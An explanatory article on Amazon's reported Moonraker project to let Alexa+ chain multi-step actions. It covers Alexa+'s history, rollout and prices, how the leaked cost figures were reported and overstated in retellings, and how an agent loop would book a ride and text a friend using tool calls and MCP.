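# Moonraker: Amazon's reported project for an Alexa that carries out multi-step tasks

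## What could Alexa+ do before Moonraker?

Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, available on Echo speakers, Fire TV and the Alexa phone app. Alexa+ is the version that Amazon rebuilt on large language models and launched in February 2025. Moonraker is the reported codename of an unreleased project to extend Alexa+ so that one spoken request could trigger several linked actions. Business Insider described the project in July 2026, based on internal planning documents. According to Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026), Alexa+ can already hail an Uber or buy a Ticketmaster ticket, and Moonraker would go on to further actions instead of stopping after one. The size of that step depends on what Alexa+ could already do, and Amazon had been advertising combined actions since launch day.

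### From fixed commands to language models

Amazon released the original Alexa in 2014 alongside the first Echo. Its software turned a spoken command into text, matched the text to one of a fixed set of "intents", such as setting a timer, playing a song or switching on a light, and then filled in the details that intent required. Given "Set a timer for ten minutes", Alexa matched the timer intent, put "ten minutes" in the slot for duration and used a rule to start the timer. Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, described the system as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. The system was predictable, but a request that no engineer had foreseen had no intent to match. Customers adapted by speaking in what one former Amazon scientist called "Alexa language".

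A large language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text and can choose which software functions to call. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, so "Get me a ride to the mall" is about seven tokens. Developers don't have to list the possible phrasings of a request beforehand. A researcher who had interned on the Alexa team gave Goldman the example of a person saying "I can't see, turn it all on", from which a model should work out that the person wants the lights on. He recalled that in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nobody at Amazon had yet proved that this would work.

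A language model produces text, so to switch on a lamp it needs a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something or return data. A tool call for a ride might hold the pickup point, destination and car size, in the exact format that the ride company's software accepts. An API is the interface that receives such requests. In a technical account of the launch, Amazon wrote that language models "don't inherently support APIs", and that its engineers had to build a new architecture to connect the two.

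An agent does more than make a single call. It is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions and checking the result of each. In Amazon's standard example, a customer has a broken oven, and Alexa+ would find a repairer through the home-services company Thumbtack, sign in, arrange the visit and report back, all without supervision.

All of this takes computing power. Each time a customer asks Alexa+ for a taxi, Amazon pays for some inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. The work happens mostly in data centers, not in the customer's speaker. Large models usually run on GPUs, a type of chip made mostly by Nvidia, and each request uses some GPU time. The reported worry about Moonraker's cost is mainly about GPUs.

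### The delays, and what followed them

Amazon first showed a language-model Alexa in September 2023. David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, said "Alexa, let's chat", asked about his favorite football team, and had the assistant write a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. The company promised to release a free preview in the US soon. By June 2024 the feature had not reached wide release, and Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees to find out why.

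One former employee said that the new Alexa had failed the company's "go/no-go criteria". The model hallucinated, stating false things as fact, and it made API calls inconsistently, a serious fault in a product that controls people's homes. Former staff also blamed a shortage of training data. Amazon had trained the Alexa model on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. They said the company was short of the newest Nvidia chips and that management put the cloud business first. Alexa Home, Alexa Music and the other divisions also each wanted to adjust the shared model for their own kind of request, and their adjustments interfered with one another.

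Amazon disputed much of this. A spokesperson called the former scientists' details "dated", said the company had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips, and denied that Alexa had lost priority. The sources were anonymous and had left the company, some within the previous six months, so their account is better evidence about 2023 than about anything Amazon shipped later.

Drawing on internal documents from August to November 2024, Del Rey (2024) reported in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* that latency, the delay between a request and the response, was still "a critical issue". Testers had given the new Alexa 4.57 out of 7 for satisfaction, against a target of 5.5. Amazon had missed at least three planned announcement dates in 2024, the last of them November 14. The new Alexa would at first have a little over 300 "skills", the add-ons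 that outside companies supply, compared with about 100,000 for the old one. About 3.8 million people, nearly a tenth of those who actively used Alexa through an Echo, owned models too old to run the new version.

Three months later Amazon announced the product anyway. At an event in New York on February 26, 2025, Panos Panay, who had succeeded Limp, introduced it as Alexa+. Fortune (2025) reported that a limited group of customers would get it in March. The new assistant ran on Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Goldman's sources had said that privacy concerns kept the Alexa team from using Claude, which Amazon denied at the time. To address the slow responses, Amazon said it had built a system that routes each request to a suitable model.

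Amazon then widened access. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Amazon was opening Alexa+ to its long waiting list and to anyone with an Echo. Panay announced the general US release on February 4, 2026, in a post quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* (2026). By then tens of millions of people had joined the trial program, which Amazon calls Early Access, and Amazon (2026) said that customers were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old Alexa. The faults of 2024 therefore did not stop the release or keep people from using Alexa+, but the usage figures don't show whether satisfaction ever reached 5.5.

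### Where it is on sale, and for how much

In the US, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription for delivery and video. Prime costs $139 a year, according to the Reuters story *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (Dunya News, 2026). Alexa+ alone costs about $240 a year, so even a household that wants only the assistant saves roughly $100 a year by joining Prime. People without Prime can also use a free text chat on Alexa.com and in the Alexa app, with a cap on use.

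Amazon has followed the same pattern in other countries, with a free trial period and then a monthly price for people without Prime. The dates and prices below come from Amazon (2026), except those in the US row.

| Country | Start of Early Access | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2025 (general release February 4, 2026) | $19.99 |
| Canada | November 20, 2025 (general release June 11, 2026) | C$27.99 |
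| Mexico | January 22, 2026 | 399 pesos |
| United Kingdom | March 19, 2026 | £19.99 |
| Italy | April 15, 2026 | €22.99 |
| Spain | April 23, 2026 | €22.99 |
| Germany and Austria | May 7, 2026 | €22.99 |
| France | May 26, 2026 | €22.99 |
| Brazil | June 18, 2026 | R$99.90 |
| Australia | August 6, 2026 | A$29.99 |
| India | September 16, 2026 | ₹2,000 |
| Japan | October 29, 2026 | ¥3,000 |

At the end of October 2026, only the US and Canada had left Early Access, and Amazon planned to add more than ten countries in 2027. Alexa+'s features vary by country. In Japan, for instance, restaurant bookings and food delivery were still to come when the trial opened.

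### What it could do through other companies

By July 2026 US customers could use Alexa+ to order and book through a fair number of outside businesses. Amazon lists rides through Uber, restaurant tables through OpenTable, meals through Grubhub and Uber Eats, hair and spa appointments through Vagaro, and home repairs through Thumbtack, as well as groceries from its own Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods. Panay told Fortune in December 2025 that Alexa+ had more than 150 partners. The 2024 documents had forecast about 200 within three years of launch, so if the two counts measure the same thing, Amazon was well ahead of its plan. Amazon had also announced that it would begin adding Expedia, Yelp, Angi and Square during 2026.

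Customers usually book through a short conversation with Alexa+. In Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+*, a help page online by May 2026, the customer asks for a ride to the mall, links a ride-company account if they haven't already, answers questions about which car to take, and confirms. The ride company then charges the card on file. Ordering food is similar, except that the order appears on the screen and changes as the customer talks.

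Alexa+ could buy tickets, although Amazon's own descriptions differ. Its main Alexa+ page, updated on July 21, 2026, mentions Ticketmaster only for reminders of when tickets go on sale (Amazon, 2025). But Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* describes a purchase from choosing seats to receiving the ticket by email, and Ticketmaster's *Transforming Ticketing with AI-Driven Innovation* tells event organizers that US fans in Early Access can buy by voice. These two detailed accounts, one of them from the seller, outweigh a short phrase in a general overview.

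Amazon kept adding ways to pay. In June 2026 it introduced advertisements on Alexa+ that let shoppers "purchase directly within an ad", according to the headline of Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026). In late July, two weeks after the Moonraker story, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that Amazon Wallet had arrived, letting users pay by voice when they make a booking.

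### Could it already combine actions?

Within the home, Alexa+ could carry out several actions from one request. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, another help page that predates the Moonraker report, states that "Alexa completes multiple requests from a single statement" and gives the example of turning on the lights in two rooms and opening the blinds. These actions are independent, so if the blinds jam, the lights still come on. Customers could also set up a Routine by voice, such as starting the coffee pot, brightening the bedroom lights and playing music every morning at seven. The customer names every action in advance, so the assistant has little left to work out when the Routine runs. After a ticket purchase, Alexa+ also adds the event to the customer's calendar, a second step that Amazon attached to the purchase.

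Moonraker reportedly concerns a different kind of request, whose actions may involve different companies and where a later action may need the result of an earlier one. For example, a text telling a friend when the car will arrive cannot go out until the ride company has given a time. Amazon claimed this ability at launch too. In a technical account from February 2025, it wrote that Alexa+ can "string together multiple such calls in a row", meaning API calls. In its example, a customer asks for a lunch reservation and wants a friend to know about it, so Alexa+ books the table and texts the friend.

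On stage the same day, Daniel Rausch, then the vice president in charge of Alexa, gave a more complex example, in which Alexa+ would book a table for two through OpenTable, order an Uber to bring a friend to lunch, and send a text with the plans. A Techlicious reporter who attended wrote that Alexa+ could do the three "all in one sequence". Sixteen months later, Android Authority illustrated what Moonraker would add with "order me a ride and text my friend", which is Rausch's example without the restaurant booking.

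Amazon had been telling customers that Alexa+ could do several things from one request, which does not fit the simplest account of Moonraker, that Alexa+ does one thing and Moonraker would do several. There is less evidence that Alexa+ could actually do this. In its live coverage of the event, Amazon (2025) introduced Rausch's example as a "glimpse into Alexa+'s future". The reporter was relaying what executives had presented, and had not tried it at home. In a later list of features, Amazon promised a whole night out "with a single request", but the sample command printed beneath only books a table. The help page on rides covers only the ride, which is weak evidence either way, since help pages tend to explain one feature at a time.

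The oven repair is more informative because the main page, as updated in July 2026, still says that the ability to navigate the web unsupervised "will enable" Alexa+ to do such jobs, almost seventeen months after the launch. The future tense may be a leftover, since the page's line about Ticketmaster also looks outdated. But Engadget's *Alexa+ preview*, an early independent trial from 2025, also found that the assistant "can't really see all tasks to completion", although it handled some fairly complex requests that had defeated the old Alexa.

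This evidence suggests that Moonraker is an attempt to deliver what Amazon promised in 2025, probably by handling longer chains of actions and failing less often. That is an inference from Amazon's public statements and one early review; nobody outside the company has published a side-by-side test of the two systems. It is consistent with Tate (2026), *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*, which says more cautiously that the project would let Alexa handle multi-step tasks "more effectively".

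## What was reported about Moonraker, and has Amazon released it?

As of December 5, 2026, Amazon had not announced or released anything under the name Moonraker, and there were no public reports that it had delayed, cancelled or renamed the project. Public information about Moonraker traces back to a single Business Insider article by Eugene Kim, published in July 2026. Kim drew on internal planning documents and at least one unnamed person.

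### The claims, and what each rests on

The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* is one of the fullest accounts of Kim's article, and it mostly makes clear which claims came from documents and which from a person. A document shows what somebody at Amazon wrote at a certain time but may be out of date, and an unnamed person who can describe the current mood may have a reason to exaggerate it. *Así es Moonraker, el plan secreto de Amazon* (Miranda, 2026) adds a date for some of the documents.

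| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Moonraker would complete several linked actions from one request | Internal planning documents |
| It was the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+ | One planning document from the first half of 2026 |
| Its GPU costs would exceed $100 million in 2026 | The same document |
| Amazon could delay it or scale it back to ease the budget | The same document |
| Amazon lined up hundreds of Nvidia GPUs for it | Other documents, from late 2025 |
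| Engineers tested it with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models | Internal documents, apparently also from late 2025 |
| Some Amazon leaders think the Alexa team has overspent on AI models | Unclear; The Next Web and Miranda give no source |
| The cost of running those models is a growing concern | One unnamed person |

Miranda describes Moonraker using a phrase from the documents that translates as "multi-request interactions", and The Next Web gives the example "book me a ride and text my friend". "Multi-request" suggests independent actions, but The Next Web also uses the phrase "linked actions", which suggests that the text message depends on the ride. Neither account gives the number of steps Amazon was aiming for or how often the system succeeded in tests.

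All three claims about Moonraker's budget come from one document. Moonraker ranked as the costliest *new* initiative in it, so running Alexa+ for existing customers may well cost more. The $100 million is a forecast of GPU costs for the calendar year. The Next Web does not break it down or say how many customers the planners had in mind.

The document's author and intended readers are also unknown. A team asking for money has reason to keep its estimate low, while a team looking for savings has reason to list a large optional item first. The forecast reportedly appeared alongside a suggestion to delay or shrink the project, so the document was more likely part of a search for savings, but that is a guess. Earlier Alexa plans have also been unreliable, as the missed announcement dates of 2024 showed.

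Miranda dates the documents about chips and testing to late 2025, some months before the budget document. The Next Web reports that Amazon had by then "lined up" hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, which could mean that it had bought them, reserved them or already started using them.

Engineers also tested Moonraker with a Sonnet model for advanced reasoning and "visual responses". Sonnet is the middle tier of Anthropic's Claude models, cheaper than Opus and more capable than Haiku. Visual responses are presumably what Alexa shows on devices with screens, such as the Echo Show. Miranda names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the models in the current Alexa+, but neither account gives the version tested with Moonraker. The claim about Sonnet is the easiest to believe, since Amazon has openly used Claude in Alexa+ from the start. But it is weak evidence about the finished product, because a company can test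 an idea with a strong outside model and later sell it with a cheaper one.

If Miranda's dates are right, Amazon was preparing chips and running tests a few months before somebody suggested cutting back. That order fits a project that had become fairly concrete before its cost became an obstacle. The dates don't show whether the tests continued into 2026 or what happened to the chips.

As The Next Web reports them, the two claims about opinion inside Amazon concern Alexa's AI models in general, not Moonraker in particular. Some leaders reportedly thought the team had overspent on the models, and one person told Business Insider that the running costs were a growing worry. The only reported sign of resistance to Moonraker itself is the option in the budget document.

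Amazon declined to comment, which is only slight evidence that the documents are genuine. The company sometimes disputes stories it considers wrong, as it did in 2024, but companies seldom discuss unreleased products, whether or not the reports about them are accurate. The Next Web also quotes an upbeat passage about Alexa+ from chief executive Andy Jassy's latest shareholder letter, which was not a response to the leak.

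### One source and many articles

The story spread within hours. Tate's article for Engadget went online on the afternoon of July 8, London time, and Miranda's followed about an hour later. Android Authority published its version early the next morning, New York time. The gadget site Gagadget ran the story in seven languages, including Stetsiuk's (Стецюк) Ukrainian version, *Amazon готує нову версію Alexa*.

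Stetsiuk, Miranda, The Next Web and Android Authority all credit Business Insider for the leak. None reports having seen the documents or names another source inside Amazon. If Kim misread a figure, all of these articles would repeat the mistake, so the $100 million forecast is only as reliable as Kim and Business Insider, however many articles repeat it.

Given what Amazon promised in 2025, it is plausible that the company ran a costly project to make chained actions work. No public information confirms or contradicts the $100 million figure or the proposal to cut back.

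The Next Web and Miranda both put "highest cost" in quotation marks, Miranda in Spanish, so the phrase almost certainly comes from Kim's original article. Miranda dates the chip documents to late 2025, but The Next Web and Android Authority don't give that date, so it is somewhat less certain.

### Where the retellings go too far

The cost figure changed the most as the story was retold. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is building a secret Alexa AI agent called Moonraker* (2026), from a newsletter about online selling, describes the project in its headline as "now Alexa+’s highest-cost initiative at over $100M in GPU spend". The text below correctly calls Moonraker a "new" initiative and the figure a projection. The headline drops "new", which ranks Moonraker above everything else in Alexa+, and presents the forecast as money already spent. Staff made that full-year forecast in the first half of 2026.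 Amazon has not published the actual total, which could be far lower if it then took up the suggestion to delay.

Android Authority also refers to a "$100 million hardware bill", but the reported phrase is "GPU costs", which might mean chips that Amazon bought or the price of computing time on chips it already owned. If the project stops, Amazon could still use any chips it bought for other work.

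The same article describes "internal disputes" over the cost and an "internal debate" about whether to delay. The Next Web reports only that one document included delay as an option and that some leaders felt the Alexa team had spent too much on models. People may well have argued about it, but planners routinely list ways to save money, so the option doesn't show that Amazon made a decision or even that anyone quarreled. No account reports that anyone at Amazon chose to delay the project, shrink it or go ahead with it in full.

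Several writers also made Moonraker sound closer to release than the evidence supports. Android Authority wrote in July 2026 that Amazon "is testing" the system and "is preparing" the GPUs, although the documents were more than six months old by Miranda's dating. Android Authority also says Moonraker "can complete" several connected tasks, while The Next Web says only that it "aims to". Android Authority and Miranda both call it Alexa's next upgrade, but neither they nor The Next Web gives a planned release date.

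Miranda also exaggerates the contrast with the existing product by writing that Alexa+ needs a separate request for every action, which is untrue of its smart-home commands. Even The Next Web overstates what Amazon's documents say when it ends its article by asking whether the payoff justifies the cost and adding that the documents "already ask it". By The Next Web's own description, the budget document was about easing pressure on spending, and the article mentions no estimate of what Moonraker might earn.

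### What Amazon has announced since July

The nearest thing to a follow-up came on July 23, about two weeks after Kim's article. In Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), a post for outside developers, one heading reads "Alexa+ completes more tasks". The post covers three things, all in preview:

- a toolkit that lets makers of smart-home devices connect more of their products' features to Alexa+
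- support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, with Lyft, Priceline, Virgin Atlantic and others due to start building on it later in 2026
- payment through Amazon Wallet for companies that connect their services to Alexa+

Most of the examples in the post involve one company or device at a time. In one, a customer says a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but the tag allows only cold water, and Alexa+ picks a suitable cycle from the 30 on the washing machine. In another, Alexa+ is meant to suggest a film, help choose the showtime and seats, and then pay through Atom Tickets. That takes several steps, but the customer makes choices along the way. Every step also goes through the same ticket seller, whereas reported examples of Moonraker combine different services.

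More partners and a single way to pay would help an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks, because each step needs a service to call. Amazon may have had that in mind, but the post does not mention Moonraker, and no source connects the two.

Amazon then launched three groups of devices in October. On October 8 it introduced its first Alexa tablets, in three sizes starting at $229. Keith (2026), in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, lists a personalized home screen and hands-free "live sessions" as the main uses of Alexa+ on them. A week later, Amazon (2026) announced two devices from Bee, its brand of gadgets that turn the wearer's conversations into summaries and reminders. Owners can connect a Bee to Alexa+ and ask aloud for their summaries and to-do lists. In its summary of that connection, Amazon does not claim that Alexa+ will carry out the items on those lists.

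In the largest launch, on October 28, Amazon introduced five products for the home. Amazon (2026) said in the announcement that customers were "asking Alexa to do more complex things", but did not specify them in that passage. The new Echo Dot has a chip component for running AI on the speaker itself, but Amazon says its purpose is to detect conversation better and filter out background noise.

A new version of the Echo Studio speaker has a camera. Alexa can use it to recognize a cereal box and help the owner reorder the cereal, or to explain the rules of a board game from its box. Nobody has reported that the camera grew out of Moonraker. The Moonraker tests did include "visual responses", but that phrase seems to mean things Alexa shows to the customer rather than things it sees through a camera.

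The missing name is weak evidence by itself, because companies rarely sell a product under its codename. Amazon could add Moonraker's abilities to Alexa+ one at a time and call them improvements. A better sign of release would be Alexa+ carrying out a single instruction from an ordinary customer that involves two companies, using the answer from one to deal with the other. Amazon advertised something close to this in 2025, so another advertisement would be much weaker evidence than an independent test.

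Amazon's silence doesn't indicate whether Moonraker is on schedule, postponed, scaled back or abandoned. No one outside the company knows the schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the project is late.

### A new head of Alexa

On October 9, the day after the tablets appeared, Amazon confirmed that it was replacing Daniel Rausch, the head of Alexa. Rausch had worked at Amazon for 17 years and had run Alexa and Echo for more than three. He had presented the lunch-plans example at the launch of Alexa+. According to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, he was to leave the unit in November and return to another job in Amazon's devices and services division in 2027.

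Rausch's successor is Aidan Marcuss, who joined Amazon from Microsoft in early 2025 and ran Fire TV, advertising and the Amazon app store. In September, Marcuss oversaw the release of a new Fire TV stick, which received mixed reviews. Kevin Keith, the vice president who wrote the tablet announcement, was to take on Marcuss's old duties temporarily while keeping the product and marketing job. Amazon gave Reuters no further detail about the changes.

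Reuters did not link the leadership change to the leak about overspending three months earlier, and it did not mention Moonraker. The timing is poor evidence of a link, because large companies move executives for many reasons and Rausch is due to stay in the same division. Marcuss's background in advertising doesn't reveal a plan for Alexa either. If Moonraker is still under way, Marcuss presumably now has a say in its budget, but Marcuss's intentions for it are not public.

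## How does an assistant carry out several actions from one request?

Amazon has not published Moonraker's design, and The Next Web does not describe how its parts fit together. But most assistants that use tools work in broadly the same way, and Amazon has published a good deal about Alexa+ for companies that want to connect to it. This information is enough to trace the request "book me a ride and text my friend" from start to finish and to see the choices Moonraker's engineers would have faced.

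### The agent loop

Speech recognition software first turns the customer's words into text. A large language model then receives the text along with context such as the recent conversation, the customer's saved details and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary English and a list of arguments, which are the values it needs to run.

The model splits the request into sub-tasks and works out which ones depend on others. It can start independent sub-tasks at once, but the ride request is less clear because the customer doesn't specify whether the message should include an arrival time. Alexa can send "I'm on my way" as soon as the booking succeeds, but a message with an arrival time has to wait for the ride company's answer.

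Orchestration software around the model decides which models and tools handle a request, in what order, and with what information. Alexa+ connects to tens of thousands of services and devices, far too many to list for the model each time, so the list has to be narrowed first. The model then picks a tool from the shorter list and fills in its arguments. If the request is for a ride, for example, the orchestration software sends the call to the ride company and adds the company's response to the model's next input.

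After reading the result, the model can call another tool, ask the customer a question, or stop and report what it has done. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop, and it repeats until the model stops.

Stopping at the right moment is part of the difficulty. When the ride company confirms a booking, the model has to detect that the text to the friend hasn't been sent yet. An assistant could stop early if its orchestration sent the whole request to a ride-booking component that has no messaging tool. This may be one reason for the limits of today's Alexa+, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

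Amazon says that just before Alexa+ calls an outside company's tool, it looks through the conversation for tools it used earlier, pulls out details such as times and information about the user, and writes a "focused prompt" to guide the choice of tool. The assistant therefore relies on the conversation history to carry details from one step to the next, and a later step can't use a detail that is missing from the history or that the assistant fails to find there.

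### A ride and a text message, step by step

Suppose Maya says, "Alexa, book me a ride and text my friend." The request lacks a destination, the friend's name and the content of the message. Alexa asks where she is going and which friend she means, and she answers, "The Central Library, and Sam."

The table shows the tool calls that could follow. The tools, people and clock times are made up, but the fares and trip lengths come from the sample data in Amazon's *Ride Booking Category Add-ons*, a guide for ride companies.

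| Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `find_contact` | name: Sam | Two matches: Sam Lee (c17) and Sam Ortiz (c42) |
| `get_ride_estimates` | pickup: 18 Alder Street; drop-off: Central Library | Standard, $12.50, 12-minute trip (estimate e301); XL, $18.00, 14-minute trip (e302); nearest car 5 minutes away |
| `book_ride` | estimate: e301; agreed fare: $12.50 | Order r88; looking for a driver |
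| `get_ride_status` | order: r88 | Driver found; pickup at 6:10, arrival at 6:22 |
| `send_message` | contact: c42; text: "On my way to the library, there about 6:22" | Delivered |

The first two calls don't depend on each other, so Alexa can make them together. It can then tell Maya that a standard car costs $12.50 and should get her there at about 6:17, and ask in one question whether to book it and whether to text Sam Ortiz or Sam Lee. Alexa doesn't spend her money until she answers "Ortiz, and yes".

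Amazon's rules come close to requiring that pause. Its *Functional Requirements*, which outside companies must meet before their services can appear on Alexa+, require an explicit "yes" before any commitment on a device without a screen. The customer must also hear the full price first, including taxes and fees. These payment rules don't apply to text messages, but reading out the friend's name adds little time when Alexa is already asking a question, and it can prevent a text to the wrong Sam, which would be hard to take back. So a "single request" can only mean that Maya states her goal once, and she still has to answer questions before Alexa finishes.

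On a shared speaker, Alexa must also identify who is talking. Each person's Alexa profile can have its own ride account, according to Amazon's *About Ride Booking with Alexa+*. If Alexa mistakes one person's voice for another's, it could charge the ride to someone else in the household.

The arrival time links the two jobs. Before the booking, the best estimate is 6:17, allowing five minutes for the nearest car to arrive and twelve for the trip. But the booking goes through at 6:01 with a driver who is nine minutes away, so the arrival time becomes 6:22. If the model wrote the text message before the booking went through, or copied the time from the wrong result, Sam would expect Maya five minutes too soon.

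Amazon's sample data could cause this kind of error. The sample has a field named "eta", which most people read as "estimated time of arrival", with the value "12 min". In the table below the sample, Amazon defines the value as the length of the trip. A model that took it for the wait before pickup, or for the total time until Maya reaches the library, would get the message wrong even though every tool had worked. Amazon does advise companies to use clear and descriptive field names.

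The guide also doesn't require ride companies to supply an arrival time. To show a booking on the screen of an Echo Show, Alexa needs the company's name, an order number and two images. The later card for tracking the ride needs addresses and pictures, and the driver's name is optional. Companies can return more, and a ride company would normally know when its car will arrive. But Amazon wrote these requirements for showing a ride to the person who booked it, and a message to a friend also needs the arrival time.

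### What if there is no car?

The ride company might have no cars available when Alexa requests estimates, or it might accept the order and then fail to find a driver. In Amazon's ride-booking guide, Alexa handles an error by sending the customer's phone a notification that opens the ride company's app. The sample message reads "We couldn't find a ride right now. Please try again in a moment."

That is a reasonable outcome for somebody who only wanted a ride, but in the chained request it leaves the message to Sam unresolved. Alexa should hold the message, because it describes a ride that doesn't exist, and tell Maya what happened. It could then offer the larger car for $18.00, try another company, or text Sam that Maya will be late. It should not book the larger car without asking her, since she agreed to $12.50.

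How well Alexa can recover from an error depends on what the ride company returns. In a good example from Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide*, a hotel search with no rooms on the chosen dates returns that fact along with other dates in the same week that the model can suggest. The guide's bad example is a message that something went wrong and the customer should try again. A ride company could likewise return the types of car it still has and how long each would take.

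Maya may also change her mind. Amazon requires that a customer who corrects one detail doesn't have to repeat the others, so "actually, make it the XL" should change the car and the fare but not the destination or the message's recipient, Sam. A correction after the booking is harder, because Alexa may have to cancel one ride to book another. Amazon says on its current help page that Alexa will mention any cancellation fee and cancel only if the customer agrees. An assistant that chains actions would also have to keep track of the fact that Sam now has an outdated message.

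### Experts, models and a browser

Amazon organizes the abilities of Alexa+ into "experts", which it defines as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular types of task, such as controlling a smart home or booking a table. By this definition, an expert need not be a separate AI model. Some experts supply facts instead of carrying out actions. In an interview for TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Daniel Rausch described "information experts" that the models use for subjects such as baseball.

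Grouping tools this way makes each choice easier. Once Alexa+ has identified a ride request, the model can choose among a handful of ride tools and ignore the ones for lamps and recipes. The drawback is that a request can belong to more than one group. Maya's request needs a ride expert and a messaging expert, and the arrival time has to pass from one to the other. Amazon said at the launch of Alexa+ that experts work together across services, but it has not published how they exchange data or which part of the system tracks unfinished jobs.

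Alexa+ also uses many models, which run on Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that offers models from several companies. *Amazon offers next-gen Alexa model as Prime perk, puts in wide release*, an article in the trade magazine Chain Store Age, puts the number of large language models at more than 70. Amazon usually names only Nova and Claude, so that count probably includes many versions of the same models.

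AWS says Alexa+ chooses a model for each customer request, which works when the request contains one job. In a chain, some steps are harder than others. Working out what Maya wants takes some judgment, while putting "6:22" into a message takes almost none. A system that chose a model for each step could use a strong one for the hard steps and a fast one for the rest, but Amazon hasn't said publicly whether Alexa+ does this.

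Some companies have no API for a job that a customer wants done. For them, Amazon added the ability to use a website as a person would, by opening pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, announced a kit for this on the day Alexa+ launched, along with two others. (An SDK, or software development kit, is a set of tools for outside programmers.)

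- The Action SDK connects Alexa+ to a company's API. Amazon began with reservations, home services and local activities.
- The Web Action SDK lets Alexa+ work through a company's website, for example to find a well-rated plumber who is free at the weekend, schedule the repair and pay.
- The Multi-Agent SDK lets Alexa+ hand a job to another company's agent, such as Suno's for making songs.

With the kit, the company that owns a website defines the tasks customers can complete there and the steps each one requires, so the web browsing is less free than Amazon's term "self-directed" suggests. Because the steps come from somebody who knows the site, Alexa+ should be more dependable than an agent working on an unfamiliar page, but it can only use sites whose owners have defined these tasks. Browsing is also slower than using an API. One API call can make a whole booking, while a website may spread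 the same booking over several pages, each of which has to load before the assistant can check it and continue.

### The developer tools of July 2026

Without a common standard, a ride company has to build a separate connection for every assistant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Amazon adopted for Alexa+ in July 2026, removes most of that work. The company runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of its tools. The assistant, acting as the client, reads the list, picks a tool and sends a call in a standard format. In a sample call from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the tool is "search" and its one argument is "otters". A ride booking would use the same format with a different tool and arguments.

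A company connects its MCP server to Alexa+ by creating an add-on. Amazon describes a registry that detects the company's tools, an AI reasoning component that decides when to use them, and an orchestrator that coordinates between those two and the customer. These are Amazon's names for the parts of the agent loop, and its description is the closest thing to a published diagram of how Alexa+ carries out tasks.

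By default, customers have to name an add-on to use it, which would make a request for several actions clumsy, such as "book me a ride with this company and text my friend with that one". The old Alexa had the same problem with its skills, which customers used by saying "Alexa, ask" and then the skill's name. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), published on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, calls this pattern "familiar but unnatural". Amazon no longer requires the name for add-ons that meet a higher quality standard. It can also send "I want a ride" straight to a company that has registered in the ride-booking category. In July, Amazon listed a screen for choosing between several linked ride companies as "coming soon".

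MCP also offers a way to carry information from one call to the next. In the worked example, `get_ride_estimates` returned the code e301 and `book_ride` sent it back, so the ride company knew which offer Maya had accepted. Amazon requires add-ons to return stable identifiers and accept them again later, so that Alexa can get from a search to a booking "reliably".

Identifiers help only while Alexa is dealing with one company. The software that sends texts can't use the code e301. The model has to find "6:22" in the ride company's response, recognize it as Maya's arrival time, and write it into a sentence for Sam. Amazon's published rules for add-ons describe in some detail how information passes between steps within one company, but leave Alexa+ to pass it between companies. Moonraker reportedly aims to handle transfers between companies, so the new developer tools would give it more services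 to call but wouldn't solve its central problem.

A tool sometimes needs more information partway through a job. If Maya were at an airport, for instance, the ride company might ask which terminal she was in. Under the July 28 version of MCP, the server replies with a list of questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Earlier versions kept a connection open while the server waited. Amazon's documentation from early August listed support for the November 2025 version, so Alexa+ was still using the older method. Alexa+ first looks for the answer in the information it already has and asks the customer only if that fails.

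### Why a speaker has less time than a chat window

In conversation, people usually start to answer within a fraction of a second. When a smart speaker is silent for a few seconds, customers wonder whether it heard them, and many will repeat themselves or give up. A chat window can show words as the model produces them, or a note that a search is in progress, and the user can look at something else while waiting. An Echo Dot has only sound and a small light to show the customer that it is working.

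Voice also adds delays that text chat doesn't have. The device has to detect whether the customer has finished speaking or only paused. It then has to recognize the words and, at the end, turn the reply into speech.

As a result, Amazon requires outside companies' MCP servers to answer in less than 500 milliseconds, round trip. It also recommends that add-ons return search results within three seconds, or say something like "Searching flights — one moment" if they can't. If both figures apply to the same search, that leaves about two and a half seconds for Alexa's own models and speech software.

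To save time, Amazon asks companies to build tools that accept all of a customer's conditions at once. In its example, a customer wants a pet-friendly hotel in Austin with parking, on certain dates and under $150, and one search tool should handle the whole request. Amazon advises against three separate tools that list destinations, list hotels and then filter them, because each adds a round trip. Companies can combine steps within their own tools, but they can't merge Lyft's booking with Amazon's text messages, so a request that involves both needs at least two calls in a row.

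Speed matters less once the customer no longer expects an immediate answer. A driver may take half a minute to accept Maya's ride, however fast the models are. Alexa could tell her at once that it has placed the order and will text Sam when a driver accepts, then finish the job in the background and notify her. To do this, the assistant has to keep the job running after the conversation ends. AWS contributed an MCP extension called Tasks for this kind of long-running work.

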